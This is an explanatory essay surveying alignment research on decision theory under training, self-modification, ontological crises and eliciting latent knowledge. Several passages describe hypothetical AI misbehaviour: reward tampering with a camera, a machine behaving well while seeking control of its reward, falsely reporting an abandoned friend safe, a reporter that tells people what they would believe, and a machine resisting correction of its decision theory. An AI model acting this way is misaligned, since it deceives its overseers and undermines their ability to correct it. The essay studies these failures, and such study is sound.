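An agent that follows updateless decision theory can still learn values. It chooses its policy before it observes anything, but that policy can make its actions depend on what it learns. The machine that manages land for a town assigns a 60% probability to the residents preferring housing and 40% to their preferring wildlife. It did best by asking them and acting on their answer, and an updateless machine would choose the same policy.

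The difference appears when the machine's choice after one answer affects what happens after the other. Suppose a conservation trust can predict the machine. If the residents prefer wildlife, the trust will give them an extra reserve worth 10, but only if it predicts that the machine would have given up 2 units of housing had they preferred housing. Before asking, the machine puts the probability that they prefer wildlife at 0.4, so it expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 from a policy of giving up the housing. An updateless machine follows this policy even after the residents say they prefer housing, so they lose 2 units in return for a reserve they would have received only if they had preferred wildlife.

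So an updateless agent can learn values, but it may never entirely stop acting on the candidates it has ruled out. This makes the choice of scale more important. Once an ordinary learner knows whether the residents prefer housing or wildlife, it no longer needs to compare the two, but the updateless agent still does. If we divide the wildlife scores by ten, the same deal loses 0.8 on average and the agent rejects it.

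Demski and Garrabrant identify another limit of the theory, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A land machine whose designers never thought of wildlife can't have a sensible policy for what to do if it discovers that the residents care about wildlife. People would want a value learner to handle such discoveries, but a fixed policy can't provide for them.

### How training affects the decision theory

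Developers usually train a system by rewarding it, without specifying its decision theory. Oesterheld asks which theory such a system will follow. He considers an agent that tries to maximise the score it gets from an overseer, which may be a person or a program. The overseer scores each action by estimating how much utility it achieved, and its method of estimation may be causal or evidential.

In one of his examples, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards and uses the amount as the reward, the agent's own decision theory determines how many boxes it takes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes one box, and an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both.

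If the overseer sees the agent's choice but not the money, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. An evidential overseer estimates that taking one box yields 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both yields 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the higher score. A causal overseer always scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher, so even an evidential agent takes both.

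Designers who want people to decide these questions should therefore have the overseer assign rewards before seeing the results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and its results, designers need to align the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. They exclude purely logical connections between copies, such as the one in the fishing problem, though Oesterheld expects the conclusions to extend to them.

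*MONA* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which resembles the case where the overseer judges only the action. The agent's foresight comes from the overseer's approval of each action rather than from later rewards. The overseer could instead play out the rest of the task and base its approval on the final reward, but *MONA* describes this as recreating ordinary reinforcement learning. If Oesterheld's analysis carries over, the agent's own decision theory would then matter again.

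*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what agents learn when their environment responds to their policy as well as their actions. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which other drivers may cut off more often once they know the cars are cautious. The agents are value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

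In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability x of taking one box. Taking one box brings an average of 10x, and taking both brings 10x + 5. An agent that always takes one box therefore gets 10, while one that always takes both gets 5. But at any given x, taking both looks better by 5. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable, and here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring might still settle on one box, because it might never learn that taking both looks better.

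The same theorem applies to the fishing problem if each copy cares only about its own user and the copies share a policy. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on overfishing, which gives each user 1. In the harbour problem, it could settle on either harbour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalises these environments, notes that taking one box is clearly optimal once the problem is formalised this way. So training can lead an agent away from the policy that earns the most reward, even when the reward is correct.

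Bell and colleagues simulated an agent that chose between two cities and received a lower reward if Death had predicted its choice. The best policy was to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time and to Damascus otherwise. The agent reliably learned this policy if it reduced its random exploration slowly enough, in tests of at least 20,000 runs per setting and 5,000 rounds per run. But in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowered the reward by ten times as much as a win raised it, the learners kept changing their policy in the five runs shown. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners would never converge.

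We can't directly infer from the theorems how current language models decide. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train such models, for later work. Language models are also trained on many human arguments about Newcomb's problem, so how a model discusses the problem may differ from how it acts when its copies are involved.

### Can the machine correct its own decision theory?

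Designers might leave decision theory to the machine. A machine with the right values and a poor decision theory will get less of what it values, so it has a reason to improve its decision theory, whereas a machine with the wrong values has no such reason to correct them. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a self-modifying causal agent would remove much of its own bad behaviour. If the fishing program can rewrite itself before anyone copies it, causal reasoning leads it to become a program that holds back, because both copies will inherit the change and Ann will get 3 instead of 1.

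But if the program can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, causal reasoning gives it no reason to, because each copy treats the other's decision as independent of its own. More generally, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would rewrite itself to handle problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite, but not those that began before it.

Problems that began before the machine could modify itself could still hurt it. Suppose the researcher with the virus obtains the machine's original code, and the machine then gets a chance to modify itself to refuse all such demands. A machine that would take this chance is better off, because the researcher could predict this from the code and would leave it alone. But the causal machine thinks its decision can't affect what the researcher predicts from the old code. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, it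 concludes that the change would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the change.

People could correct the machine's decision theory if the machine let them, but a machine that judges proposed changes by its present theory may resist. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda raises a similar concern about value learning. An agent that is uncertain about values can learn from people and still resist changes to the framework it uses to learn.

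Designers could instead ask the machine to find the decision theory that people would choose if they had more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein consider this possible but point out that people would first have to trust the machine to make that decision well. The machine might not need a perfect decision theory to do this, but it would need one good enough to carry out the inquiry and accept the result. Nobody has established how good that is.

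The argument for lock-in assumes an idealised agent that consistently follows causal decision theory, and a trained system may not consistently follow any one theory. Even the idealised agent fixes most of its future problems and remains vulnerable mainly to those who can predict it from its earlier code. Oesterheld thinks the main theories probably recommend the same actions in most situations. A flawed decision theory therefore seems less dangerous than wrong values in ordinary use, but it could lead to serious losses when a powerful machine deals with its own copies or with people who know its code.

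## What happens to a goal when the machine's picture of the world changes?

A machine with the right values and a sound decision rule can still lose its goal by learning something new about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal was stated in terms of an ontology it has since replaced, so it has to work out what the goal means in the new one before it can plan how to achieve it.

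De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. This goal is easy to state in terms of the movement of atoms. But quantum physics has no clearly defined atoms, and the agent's new model may not contain them at all. Its programmers could prevent this crisis by never letting the agent replace its ontology, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful.

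### The diamond-maker

Soares imagines programmers who train a machine to make diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms, so they label each example outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To connect these labels to the machine's world-model, they look at how the model represents atoms and write a tool that finds atoms in it.

Later the machine develops a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in this model, so it gives the same score to every outcome the machine thinks likely. A person would conclude that the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons when they said carbon, but nobody has given the machine a way to reach that conclusion.

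The machine does not simply stop. It still gives a tiny probability to worlds in which carbon atoms are fundamental, and these are now the only worlds where its actions affect its score. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes one such world. It consists of old-fashioned atoms and contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. Suppose the machine gives this world a probability of one in a million and has two plans:

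- Build a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond. If nuclear physics is true, the tool finds no carbon in it. If the machine is inside a simulation, the diamond is only simulated. The expected utility is 0.
- Spend everything on trying to influence the world outside the simulation, with a 1% chance of producing one gram of diamond there. The expected utility is 0.000001 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00000001.

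The machine chooses the second plan whatever the size of the number, because nothing else scores at all. According to LessWrong, giving every nuclear world the same utility has the same effect on the machine's choices as giving those worlds a probability of zero. The machine therefore acts as if nuclear physics were false, even though it calculates that nuclear physics is almost certainly true. Its behavior is hard to predict, but it could use up a great deal of matter and energy.

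A cruder machine might fail more safely. Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives something else.

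An ontological crisis can occur even without new physics, such as when the diamond-maker rewrites its model to run faster and the programmers' tool can no longer find carbon in it. The machine could ask the programmers for help, but according to LessWrong, it would first have to find them in its new model.

Even the obvious repair involves a decision about values. Some carbon atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six. An atomic model doesn't distinguish them from ordinary carbon, so the original goal leaves open whether diamond made from them should count. This hardly matters for diamond, but LessWrong compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knows only humans and rocks can value people without deciding what makes something a person. Once they learn that minds depend on brains with many parts, any definition of a person based on those parts will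 also determine how much a chimpanzee counts.

### Goals about observations

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of the machine's observations. A new theory of physics changes what the machine thinks is causing the images on its camera, but not which images the camera can produce. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, works this way. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and tries to maximise a reward it receives along with its other observations.

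Giving AIXI a goal about diamonds instead would be hard, because its hypotheses can be any programs that predict its observations. In the most extreme case LessWrong describes, a program makes good predictions by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation is trying to predict them. The utility function would have to identify that civilisation in the simulation and compute the amount of diamond from its thoughts about diamond.

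De Blanc accepts that people and other animals rely partly on reward signals, but he rejects using them to define a machine's goal. A machine's builders care about how it changes the world, and reward is only a proxy for those changes. He wants the utility function to refer directly to the changes, because an agent may learn to manipulate an external system that gives rewards.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a companion report, gives the example of a machine rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling faces. A capable machine would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people controlled the reward and withheld it when they noticed such tricks, the machine would behave well while it looked for a way to take control of the reward. According to Soares, it achieves the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to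 get the reward. Better sensors make cheating harder, but nobody can guarantee that they make it harder than doing the job.

Basing the goal on the operator's observations works no better. In another of Soares's examples, the operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. Suppose the operator values the friend's safety at 10 and the improvements at 3. A goal based on what the operator observes then rates abandoning the friend at 13 and rescuing the friend at 10, even though abandoning the friend actually achieves only the 3 from the improvements.

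Soares uses this example to criticise existing forms of inverse reinforcement learning, but it also shows why observations are a tempting basis for a goal. A goal about observations still applies after any change of ontology because it never refers to the world behind them. The operator wants the friend to be safe in that world, so a machine with the same goal must be able to identify the friend in each new model.

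### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function from the old ontology into the new one. He uses finite-state models, in which the world has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the machine acts, the world moves to a new state, and the machine observes something that depends on that state. For each action x, a model has a table Tˣ of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. It also has a table A of the probabilities of each observation in each state. T₀ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ and A₁ to the new one.

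The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can match a new state with several old states and give each a probability. The value of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one in a way that preserves it. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly such a match. He defends the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This argument is convincing for a small correction, but less so for a change as large as the one from atoms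 to quantum fields, where a machine would most need help.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. If the maps are good, the machine should be able to translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate that result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when it starts with an old state and predicts through the new model. Both models should also predict the same observations.

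De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 if the two are the same and grows as q gives less probability to what really happens. He adds up the divergences over all the columns of each table (one column for each starting state) and looks for the maps that minimise the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

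The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which gives the matrices the wrong dimensions. However, de Blanc's description in words matches the terms above.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on a machine in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The machine can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

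His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence. The best map from ten runs gives the first two columns below. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a second goal, which is to stand in the second cell from the left.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell from the left |
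|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end translates exactly. The map matches the old right end to the new one because, in both models, the machine can see when it has reached the end wall and moving right from there has no effect. De Blanc mentions a less natural answer, which is to stop one step short of the end, because the old right end was also the fourth cell from the left and the corridor is longer than the machine expected.

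The middle cell has no such counterpart. If the machine moves right from there, it always reaches cell 4. The detour through the old model first turns the middle cell into old cell 2 or old cell 3 with about equal probability. The move then leads to old cell 3 or old cell 4, and translating back gives cell 4 a probability of only about 36%, with about 50% for the right end and 14% for the middle cell. This prediction adds ln(1/0.36) ≈ 1.02 to the total divergence, while moving right at the right end adds nothing. The best map is therefore a compromise, and the even split reflects the middle cell's position halfway between the others. The slight preference for old cell 2 is probably an accident of the search, since the corridor is symmetrical.

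If the goal is the second cell from the left, the machine will still go to cell 2 when it can. But the middle cell is now worth about half as much as cell 2, although the old goal gave value to only one cell. If trying for cell 2 gives the machine a 40% chance of getting there and otherwise leaves it in a cell worth 0, it will choose the middle cell, which is worth 0.503 for certain. The formula values the middle cell as if it had some chance of being old cell 2, even though the machine knows exactly where it is.

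Whether cell 2 is the right answer depends on why the programmers chose the second cell from the left in the four-cell corridor. That cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the five-cell corridor, cell 2 is one step from the left end, but the cell two steps from the right end is cell 3. If the programmers wanted the machine to stand by a door two steps from the right end, it will stand in the wrong place. Neither corridor model includes the door, so no comparison of the two could have revealed the mistake.

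De Blanc checks the maps by translating from one model to the other and back. If no information were lost, each cell would return to itself with probability 1. He reports that the result is close to this in both directions. The claim is fair for the old cells, since old cells 2 and 3 return to themselves about 85% and 86% of the time and the end cells always do. His paper gives a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 comes back as old cell 1, but this must be an error. Multiplying the printed matrices gives 0.001, and the probabilities for old cell 3 then add up to 1 instead of 1.136.

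The claim is too strong for the new cells, because the middle cell returns to itself only 27.6% of the time. Suppose a machine with the five-cell model has the goal of standing in the middle cell. It switches to the four-cell model, perhaps to save computing time, and later switches back, translating its goal each time. Cell 2 is then worth 0.270, the middle cell 0.276 and cell 4 0.283, so the machine goes to cell 4 instead of the middle cell, even though both translations were fairly good.

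### Limits of the method

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc and says it becomes impractical for large models. The two corridor maps have only 20 entries each, but a world described by just 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states, and a map between two models of that size has about 10²⁴ entries. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change can improve even though a better map exists. A machine that stopped at one of the worse maps would translate its goal differently. The method assumes the machine keeps the same sensors and possible actions. De Blanc leaves open what to do if these change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states of the world are continuous.

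A faster computer would help with some of this, but not with the door problem. The map depends on how well each model predicts, not on the utility function. In the hidden friend case, "safe" and "abandoned, but reported safe" produce the same observations. They differ only in their transition tables, and the method gives a mistake about the friend no more weight than a mistake about the furniture.

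De Blanc imagines programmers writing a utility function for one ontology they understand and translating it into a family of others before they switch the machine on. They could then inspect the translations, but only for the ontologies they had included. He also considers giving the machine a single model and the utility of only some of its states, leaving the machine to generalise to the rest. That would make the translation problem more like ordinary value learning, with the same risk that the examples fit several different goals. Soares considers having the machine return to its labelled examples whenever it finds a better model and work out again what the labels referred to. He finds this promising but thinks it needs new ideas. In 2015 he called de Blanc's work preliminary and the problem open.

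Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that the ontology identification problem is really several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest are those where a bridge law connects the two descriptions, as when physicists explain heat by the movement of molecules. Carbon seems to be one of these cases. The problem is harder when one thing in the old model corresponds to many different things in the new one, as pain may correspond to different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. Sometimes the goal turns out to refer to nothing, as when somebody asks a machine to find a sister who doesn't exist. Pärnpuu's division suggests that solving the problem for diamond would tell us little about how to solve it for pain.

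The danger depends on how the translation fails. Pärnpuu reports a classification by Stuart Armstrong in which a machine that can no longer make sense of the world poses no danger. The most dangerous machine is one whose goal has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. In a mild version of this problem, a machine in the corridor whose goal is the second cell from the left passes every test in which that cell is easy to reach. Its extra preference for the middle cell shows only when the second cell is hard to reach.

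### Ontological crises in people

De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since a machine that serves human values might need to do the same. Dai is not sure that people have a method to copy. He argues that their everyday model of the world treats the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic things. In this model, pain works like a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so a machine that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

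Learning physics should therefore cause an ontological crisis in people, yet most take it calmly. One commenter on Dai's post said that knowing apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them. Dai thinks people keep their old ontology and their old values, and use physics only to improve their predictions in certain situations. They therefore don't have to decide which patterns of particles are pain, or which pattern is themselves. He calls this rather clever, but doubts it would still work in a future where people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds.

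Designers could imitate this by having a machine predict with physics and judge outcomes in everyday terms. But the machine would still need a way to translate between the two descriptions, and people do this with senses and habits that evolved for ordinary circumstances. Another commenter argued that these senses and habits are enough. The world produces a person's picture of it and the picture produces a judgement, so the two steps together define a judgement about the world, whatever the world is made of. But the person's picture may be wrong. The operator who wrongly believes the friend is safe judges the situation to be good, and a machine that relied on this judgement would have no reason to rescue the friend.

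People do sometimes have an ontological crisis. LessWrong compares the diamond-maker to somebody who learns that everything is made of atoms and can no longer see where love or free will could fit. This person's feelings respond to people, not to descriptions of particles, so a world of particles seems meaningless. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example, but Dai thinks it is a mild crisis, if it is one at all, because the self, other people and matter are all still there. A commenter replied with an imaginary believer who cares above all about avoiding God's displeasure. After losing faith, this person can choose only by considerations that had hardly affected their choices before. Dai questioned whether anybody really has such values, since religious people often break what they believe are God's commands. Another commenter points out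 that learning something is real but not fundamental is much less serious than learning it never existed. By that standard, losing faith is worse than learning about atoms, even if it changes less of the person's ontology.

Dai thinks human values may have no acceptable translation into physics. People dislike arbitrary moral rules, so a translation would have to follow from some principle, and evolution may have put their world-models together too haphazardly for any principle to fit. A commenter thought the problem was having too many translations, because many will work if we only require the change-collecting robot to keep collecting change in the house it was built for. The corridor example supports the commenter, since both cell 2 and the middle cell preserve something of the old goal. But this doesn't remove Dai's worry, because choosing among many translations without a reason is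 also arbitrary.

Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that in the usual examples, it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Nearly everyone agrees about carbon nuclei and the end of the corridor, so we can tell whether a method gives the right answer. According to a comment on Dai's post, people respond to the problem of free will in different ways, some by denying that they are physical systems and others by changing their idea of free will to fit physics. A machine could not find the right way to translate a value like this just by asking what people do.

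## Can a learned concept keep its meaning across world-models?

De Blanc's map translates a goal by comparing the machine's old model with its new one, so it can preserve only what the old model contained. Other proposals rely on something outside the old model, such as the examples people labelled, people's own picture of the world, or features that any good model would have to include. These proposals generally work better for a concept like "diamond" than for values.

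### Returning to the examples

The concept of diamond can illustrate Soares's idea of returning to the labelled examples. Suppose the machine's instruments record a thousand lumps of material, and programmers label each recording "diamond" or "not diamond". When the machine adopts a world-model based on nuclear physics, it works out again what the lumps labelled "diamond" have in common. It can do this with the methods it already uses to infer the causes of its other observations, so nobody has to write a new tool for finding carbon.

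A machine that interpreted the same recordings afresh in each new model would not build up errors from one model to the next. It would avoid the error in de Blanc's corridor, where translating a goal into the smaller model and back moved it from the middle cell to a neighbouring one.

Each label has many possible causes. The lump reflects light, the light forms an image, and a programmer looks at the image and types "diamond". The label correlates with the image and the programmer's opinion as reliably as with the lump, and a better model will describe all three in more detail. The lump itself can also be described as a gemstone, a crystal or a set of nuclei.

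Soares therefore suspects that researchers need to understand how a machine can build a model with several levels of description. People rarely think about their surroundings as atoms, and they state their goals using what Soares and Fallenstein call high-level notions, such as money or flourishing humans. If the machine's model described people at one level and particles at another, the machine could replace its particle physics and keep its goal defined in terms of people. But a machine that learns only to predict may never build the level that people use, and Soares accepts that the labelled states may not match any single level of its model.

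Returning to the examples helps less when the machine learns by modelling its operator. While it models her as a simple reward-maximiser, her preferences are a table of numbers that a rule can look up. What she does, what she says she wants and what she would want after reflection all come from that table. Once the machine models her as a body made of cells, its model no longer contains the table. Some of her brain activity moves her hand towards a cigarette, some produces the sentence "I want to quit", and some would occur only if she thought about smoking for a week. "Preference" could therefore refer to at least three things, which conflict, whereas carbon had one obvious counterpart in the new physics. Soares has no method for keeping the rules that look up her preferences working after this change.

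### What people's concepts point to

John Wentworth finds the same difficulty in the people who supply the goal. His essay *The Pointers Problem* represents a person as an agent that maximises expected utility. That utility depends mostly on latent variables, which are things a model infers but does not observe. For example, people infer another person's happiness, or even the presence of a tree, from the light and sound they receive.

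People want these latent variables to be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. In the essay's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures may not reveal. If the person takes 100 points off a world when they notice a genocide, and 40% of the sets of pictures reveal it, the genocide lowers that world's score by 40 points on average. The system can recover all 40 points by preventing the killing or by keeping it out of the news, and the second may be easier.

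If the system instead described its planned actions and asked the person to rank those, the rankings could be wrong, because the person can't work out all the effects of a complicated plan and may have false beliefs about how the world works. Some plans may not fit the person's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fit the model of someone who lived centuries ago. Watching what the person does is no better, because people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and their behavior can't reveal that.

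If the machine plans with the person's world-model, it inherits the person's mistakes, but its own world-model may not contain the things the person values. *The Pointers Problem* is about which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model. "Tree" plausibly corresponds to something, because the same pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree helps to predict the next, so even an alien could notice it. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, so a machine trying to make ghosts happy for somebody's sake would have nothing in the world to act on.

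Wentworth concludes that the conceptually hard part of the problem is the pointers, not the values. The ghost example suggests that the two are harder to separate than that implies. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy and then learns that there are none might want the machine to respect the wishes of the dead, comfort the bereaved, or forget the matter. A complete account of what exists would not settle which of these the machine should do, because that depends on what about ghosts mattered to the person.

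### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to get honest answers from a machine that already understands the world better than people do. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, whose announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

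Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like. A plan that hides a theft by tampering with the camera can therefore score as well as one that protects the diamond. But the predictor could hardly predict the footage without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

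People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when a plan would fool the person, which is when an honest answer matters most. Mistakes in the training data favor the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, a perfect simulator scores 100% because it reproduces their mistakes, while a perfect translator scores 99.5%.

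Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a plausible case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. These are some of the rounds:

| Proposal | Why it might produce the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| People operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results themselves | The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
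| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can then label cleverer tricks correctly | Training may discover facts more cheaply than people can learn them, so some tricks stay beyond people |
| People adopt whichever model predicts best | People then understand everything the predictor does | The best model may contain nothing that matches "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | The translator needs only definitions, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The translator grows with the predictor, but the simulator does not |
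| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's calculations | Reasoning as a person would may be quick enough on the training questions |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's calculations | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | If a thief first rigs the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft |

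To illustrate the counterexample about complexity, suppose that describing how people reason takes a million lines of code. The simulator needs those million lines however sophisticated the predictor is. A translator might need a thousand lines for a simple predictor but ten million for one that represents the world in terms of quantum fields, in which case the penalty on complexity favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found the penalty on slowness more hopeful, but left open whether anyone could choose training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

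The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a strategy that compares two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers can differ without being honest, for example if it answers "yes" in one world and "certainly" in the other.

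This method looks for the worst case. A counterexample shows that a proposal could fail, but not that ordinary training would be likely to produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They also restrict the problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Whether a frightened patient freely consented to an operation may not have a clear answer. They argue that clear answers to narrow questions may still be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful machine. If so, the machine could report the facts while people did more of the judging, and it would have less to learn about their values.

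### Concepts that different learners must share

An honest reporter is possible only if the machine's concepts determine the human ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a certain condition guarantees this. In its setup, two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables.

Suppose the observations are a leaf from the north side of a tree and a leaf from the south side, and Alice explains their resemblance by the tree's species. Her concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

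- Mediation: once Alice knows the species, neither leaf tells her anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where X₁ and X₂ are the leaves and Λ is the species.
- Redundancy: either leaf is enough to identify the species, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Bob may think about genes, or something Alice has never heard of, instead of species. But if his concept also satisfies mediation, the theorem guarantees that it determines the species. In the exact case, this is because the two leaves are independent once Bob's concept is fixed, yet the species Alice reads from one always equals the species she reads from the other. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. So for each state of Bob's concept, the tree can be only one species.

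Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the north leaf itself as his concept, because someone who knows that leaf completely can learn nothing more about it from the south leaf. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if the north leaf alone reveals the species. The same argument applies to the south leaf. So if her concept already satisfies mediation, it must also satisfy redundancy to guarantee a translation for every concept Bob might use.

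Real concepts meet such conditions only roughly, so the theorem allows for error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which even knowing the exact bias barely helps to predict the majority.

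A small average error is therefore less reassuring for values than for coins. Suppose that in one situation in a million, the machine's concepts leave it completely open whether something is a person. This adds only a millionth of a bit to the average error. But a powerful machine might create such situations on purpose, as when it fills the world with smiling figurines, and they would then no longer be rare.

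Many concepts are not natural latents. Suppose a drought has marked both leaves, but too faintly for anyone to recognise it from one leaf. The species then no longer explains everything the leaves share, so mediation fails. Adding the drought to the concept restores mediation but breaks redundancy. The learners' predictions about the two observations must also agree, though their other predictions may differ, so the theorem does not apply where a machine predicts much better than people do. Even where it applies, it proves only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the learners still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. A machine that met the theorem's conditions could therefore still have a reporter that simulates people.

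### What trained networks have in common

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds share most of their concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the possible meanings. Researchers find structures inside neural networks that people can interpret. Engineers have merged networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. The evidence from merging is weaker where the networks are modified copies of one original, because their common origin could explain what they share.

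An early experiment, *Asking without Telling* (2020), found less agreement between ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time. The experimenters trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to form its own categories. They then compared the categories from five runs with ones that people had labelled. ELMo had a distinct category for people and BERT had one for dates, while both separated small numbers from large ones. The experimenters warn that their test can miss categories that are present, so it is better evidence of what the models shared than of what they lacked.

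Finding a concept in a network also doesn't guarantee that a designer can attach a goal to it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that break a network's internal activity into features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Artificially changing one feature often altered several concepts at once, even under idealised conditions. A designer who built a machine to maximise a feature that responded only to happiness might therefore capture just part of that concept and affect others as well.

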